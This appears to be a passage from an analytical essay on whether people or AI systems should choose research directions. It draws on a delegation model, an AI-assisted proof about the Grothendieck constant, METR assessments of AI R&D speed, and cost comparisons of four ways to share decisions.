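|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the person wants what the organization wants, a half-reliable AI is worse than none, because its help doesn't make up for the lost human effort. If their interests differ, the AI only has to be moderately reliable to be worth having.

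Giving the person authority encourages more effort, but it means accepting the person's favorite project. Athey and colleagues show that when *E* is 0.3 and *α* is 0.6, the person should have authority only if it makes them over 40% more likely to find a good project than they would be under AI authority. If *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should have authority however hard the person would work.

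This is a clear formal case for AI authority, but it assumes an AI that either finds the organization's best project or reports having no information. The overconfident agents described earlier don't fit that assumption. The table also makes having no AI look better than it should, because it assumes that an unaided person always finds a good project. Researchers may also investigate out of curiosity, whoever makes the final choice. The results show how a better AI could lead to worse choices, but they don't measure how often this happens.

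Athey and colleagues find that an organization may even prefer a less reliable AI so that people keep putting in effort. A research team could try the less wasteful approach of asking the reviewer to choose before seeing the AI's ranking, then following that choice in a random share of cases. The reviewer would then have a reason to investigate, and the team would have separate choices from the reviewer and the AI, which it needs to measure the gain from review.

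### Six failed routes and a seventh

A recent mathematics project gives a detailed record of people redirecting AI research. It concerned the Grothendieck constant, whose exact value mathematicians have tried to find since 1953. The constant comes from a problem about a grid of numbers. Each row and each column gets a sign, +1 or −1, and each number is multiplied by the signs of its row and column. Finding the signs that give the largest total is very hard for big grids. Computers can quickly solve an easier version that replaces each sign with an arrow of length 1. The Grothendieck constant is the largest factor by which the easier version's total can exceed the true one.

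Mathematicians already knew that the Grothendieck constant lay between about 1.6769 and 1.7822. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, narrowed the range to 1.7135–1.7818. The new upper limit came from earlier conversations with a language model. The new lower limit came from an AI research system that ran from June 16 to July 24, 2026.

In each of about 240 sessions, a reasoning model read the reports of earlier sessions, chose a direction and worked out how to pursue it. It could ask a coding agent to run calculations. Up to five sessions ran at once. The researchers read the reports from time to time and steered the work by writing instructions, about 40 over the whole run, in a file that the agents checked. The reasoning model cost about $5,400.

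The system first tried to lower the upper limit, which required a better method for turning the arrows back into signs. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six routes, and all six failed because removing an unwanted part of a key formula also weakened the part that made the method work. The system recorded each failure and then began a seventh variation of the same search.

In session 18, the researchers told the system to stop looking for a way around the obstacle and try to prove that it couldn't be avoided. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev proved that methods of this kind can come arbitrarily close to the true constant, so a limit on how well all such methods can perform gives a lower limit on the constant. Li and colleagues write that their intervention "supplied no new mathematics". The problem statement had suggested this approach from the start, and the system had already collected the evidence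 without making the connection.

People stepped in at two more important points. The system soon proved a limit for methods that work in two dimensions, then spent fourteen sessions trying to extend it to all dimensions. It kept proving partial results and recording them as progress. The researchers told it to stop refining the two-dimensional case and spend several sessions on theory alone. In the second of these sessions, the system found the central idea, which was to state the limit in a form that still holds when methods are averaged.

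This idea offered a family of possible lower limits, and the system aimed for the strongest one it could prove. The researchers asked it to prove any new limit completely before trying for a better one. It then proved that the constant is at least 6π/11, or about 1.7136. Within a week it also produced two stronger limits, which passed its own checks but hadn't yet been verified by Li and colleagues.

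People supplied the starting framework and the candidate directions, set the priorities, and redirected the work. They also kept changing what the system stored in its memory and how. The system did almost all the technical work, including finding the central idea and constructing the proof, which the researchers then verified and rewrote.

Li and colleagues conclude that the system was strong at technical work but much less reliable at deciding what to do next. They suggest this is because published papers contain many finished proofs but few records of abandoned approaches and changes of direction, so models have little to learn such decisions from. This explanation is plausible, but the project didn't test it.

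The researchers didn't run the system without human directives, so we don't know how much the directives helped. The system might have changed course by itself a few sessions later. A standing instruction to look for a common cause after several similar failures might also have worked, since the person mainly helped by noticing when the search needed a new question. In *Iteris*, failed proofs prompted a similar change of course.

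*Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an older project, has the same limitation. It used mostly general prompts, such as asking a model to check its answer with code, to solve a competition problem. GPT-5 first gave a confident wrong answer, but found its own error when a person told it to work through small cases. A later hint to focus on perfect squares was much more specific, which weakens the claim that general guidance was enough. The models are long out of date, and Wu and colleagues didn't run the full method without a person.

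Newer systems have produced important results with less steering. Li and colleagues contrast their project with OpenAI's solutions to ten open problems, where an unreleased model found the core results on its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes an account of another system that proved a well-known conjecture on the third day of its run. People then set it to work on related problems. These successes show that some problems don't need a person to change the direction partway through, but not how often a system working alone stays on a bad route, because failed runs attract less attention.

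The Grothendieck project also had trouble with the summaries that carried information between sessions. In session 4, the system wrote a quick program for estimating scores and noted that the scores were safe only for exploration. The system lost that warning as it rewrote its summary, and by session 44 one of the scores had become the project's record upper limit. The system later withdrew that limit using a test that it had proved in session 8, lost, and had to prove again. The missing facts were still in the original records. A person with formal authority over a decision may therefore miss a warning that should change it if they rely only on an AI's summary.

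### What do laboratories do now?

People still seem to choose the main directions at leading AI companies. The May 2026 METR risk assessment that Kanke cites found no evidence that four such companies relied on agents for agendas or budgets. Practice may have changed since then, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that it never happens.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division. The company says its model Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still far behind at choosing goals. Anthropic compares this to a career in which new employees carry out tasks others have specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

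More recent evidence is mostly about speed. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. These figures don't show who chose the directions, since a company can speed up greatly by having agents run experiments that people chose. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

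METR also tested publicly available models on tasks that call for more judgment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result is relevant to choosing research directions because designing a useful test requires judging what is worth measuring, but it again relies on staff opinion.

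### Do the arguments for human authority hold up?

One argument for keeping these decisions with people is that people make them better than AI does. TASTE, METR's tests and the Grothendieck project all give this some support. In *The Mathematician Leads* (Hofer, 2026), the mathematician reports that a model working on an uncertain argument sometimes drifted toward a familiar neighboring problem because it was easier. He now instructs it to preserve the intended direction of an idea before breaking it into parts, and to treat any request for agreement as a request to look for errors. He thinks the mathematician should remain responsible for the agenda and for deciding which directions to pursue or abandon.

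But people's judgment isn't always better. In TasteVal, where feedback came quickly, the best model beat the experts. A strict human reviewer might have stopped some of the methods that worked in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project. People can also impose their habits on a machine. Hofer keeps a "research profile" of instructions based on his corrections, and he warns that such a profile can preserve blind spots as well as good judgment. He recommends testing each instruction on later work and removing it if it doesn't help. He doesn't claim to have shown that the approach works.

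Human ideas also failed to raise scores in the jailbreak experiment, in which some teams of agents started from researchers' suggestions. But that experiment tested suggestions made at the start of a run. In the Grothendieck project, people helped by responding to a pattern of failures that emerged during the work. A researcher with only a few hours to spare might therefore do better to read about the failures halfway through than to suggest a starting point.

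Even if people choose research directions better than AI does now, that may change. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself entirely on its own. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not whether people should give up control. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show that models' judgment about open-ended research is improving as quickly.

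Still, a team that fixes a person's role based on one model's weaknesses may soon be doing unnecessary reviews. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates. Under the review rule, the team would re-estimate the gain from review for each new model and each kind of choice. If the AI starts being right in half of its disagreements with the reviewer, the review no longer improves accuracy and would need another justification.

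People may also be useful because they make different mistakes from AI. Suppose an AI picks the better of two branches 80% of the time and a person does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 62% of choices and are right in about 90% of those. When they disagree, the AI is right 63% of the time, so the person shouldn't overrule it. But the team can use their disagreements to find the choices where short trials of both branches would help most. If those trials always found the better branch, the team would choose correctly 94% of the time.

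This is a good argument for asking a person's opinion, but not for giving that person the final say. The reviewer and the AI may also make the same mistakes, either because the reviewer read the AI's reasoning first or because both learned the same mistaken assumption from the same papers. A model from another company could provide a second opinion more cheaply, although Kanke found that different models tend to favor the same obvious follow-ups.

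Other choices depend on values, so better prediction doesn't settle them. A laboratory might have to choose between a likely small improvement for many patients and an unlikely cure for a few. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should keep authority over such choices even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They answer the objection that an AI might know exactly what people value by arguing that people form their values partly by deliberating with one another. Even a perfect forecast of an election wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

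The comparison is convincing for a public research agenda, but current practice is often nothing like an election. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. They welcome AI that collects public preferences and proposes agendas, and they want more people to deliberate about the results. When a company's managers set research priorities in private, their choices don't have much democratic authority just because people made them.

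People can also die if human direction delays a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use an AI-discovered treatment that works in clinical trials while researchers are still learning why it works, as doctors did with general anesthesia for more than a century. They also concede that in extreme urgency, speed may matter more than understanding, even in how people conduct the research. The reply about treatments covers delays after a discovery, but not earlier delays, when a busy committee hasn't yet approved the branch of research that would find the cure.

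The argument from values applies strongly to only some decisions. It gives people a strong claim to choose between cancer research and astronomy, but a weak one to choose between reweighting data and self-training when both are meant to improve the same score. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices if they keep control of the standards. They also note that a choice of method can involve values, for instance when it determines how much evidence is enough before a high-stakes decision. A team should look at what a choice affects before calling it technical.

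Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. Heidari and Mohseni point out that AI systems currently have no reputation at stake and the scientific community can't sanction them as it can its members. They also want a check that doesn't depend on the systems, until people can independently confirm that the systems are reliable and pursue human aims. Such a check matters most when a mistake would be hard to detect or reverse.

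Accountability doesn't require a person to choose every branch. A laboratory director can answer for a decision to delegate, much as directors already answer for their staff's choices. Someone who signs a list without understanding it is only formally accountable. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. They ask people to set the standards for judging AI proposals, give reasons for the ones they adopt, keep a real power to reject them, and override them openly. These conditions still let agents make many of the choices.

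Asaria and colleagues would use that room, and their argument against relying on a single planner applies to human planners as much as to AI ones. It supports spreading decisions among many agents but doesn't establish whether those agents choose well. In their own system, a person still makes the decisions and controls the budget.

### Four ways to share the decision

A team can have a person choose every branch or let an AI choose freely within a budget. Between these extremes, the AI can propose branches for approval, or it can start them and let a person stop them later. Aghion and Tirole call this last arrangement contingent delegation. Stopping a project causes some loss, so the manager steps in only if letting it continue would cause a greater one.

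The table compares the four options for a choice that commits 100 agent-hours, with accuracies of 60% for the AI and 77% for the person. In this example, the person takes three hours to choose without AI, or one hour to do a review or a later check. The later check comes after 20 agent-hours, catches 80% of bad branches and never stops a good one. The two accuracies come from TASTE, and the other figures are invented.

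| Arrangement | Expected cost of mistakes | Cost of the person's time | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses every branch | $506 | $300 | $806 | Agents wait, and the person's blind spots go unchallenged |
| AI proposes, person approves | $506 | $100 | $606 | Approval becomes automatic |
| AI starts branches, person can stop them | $317 | $100 | $417 | Slow starters look like failures |
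| AI chooses within a human budget | $880 | $0 | $880 | One shared error can use up the budget |

If the person approves the AI's proposals without really reviewing them, the mistakes in the second arrangement cost $880 instead of $506, and the team still pays for the person's time. The third arrangement does best in this case because early results make a bad branch easier to recognize. It remains cheaper than approval in advance as long as the check catches more than about 53% of bad branches, which it won't if the early experiments are too small to be informative, as they were in the six-day projects.

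The order changes when less is at stake. For a 20-hour trial, letting the AI choose costs $176 on average, while reviewing its choice costs about $201. A team could therefore let agents choose small trials within a budget, check larger branches after they have started, and leave the choice of problem to people. Later checks don't protect a branch that an agent has already dropped, so a person has to review that decision before the work stops.
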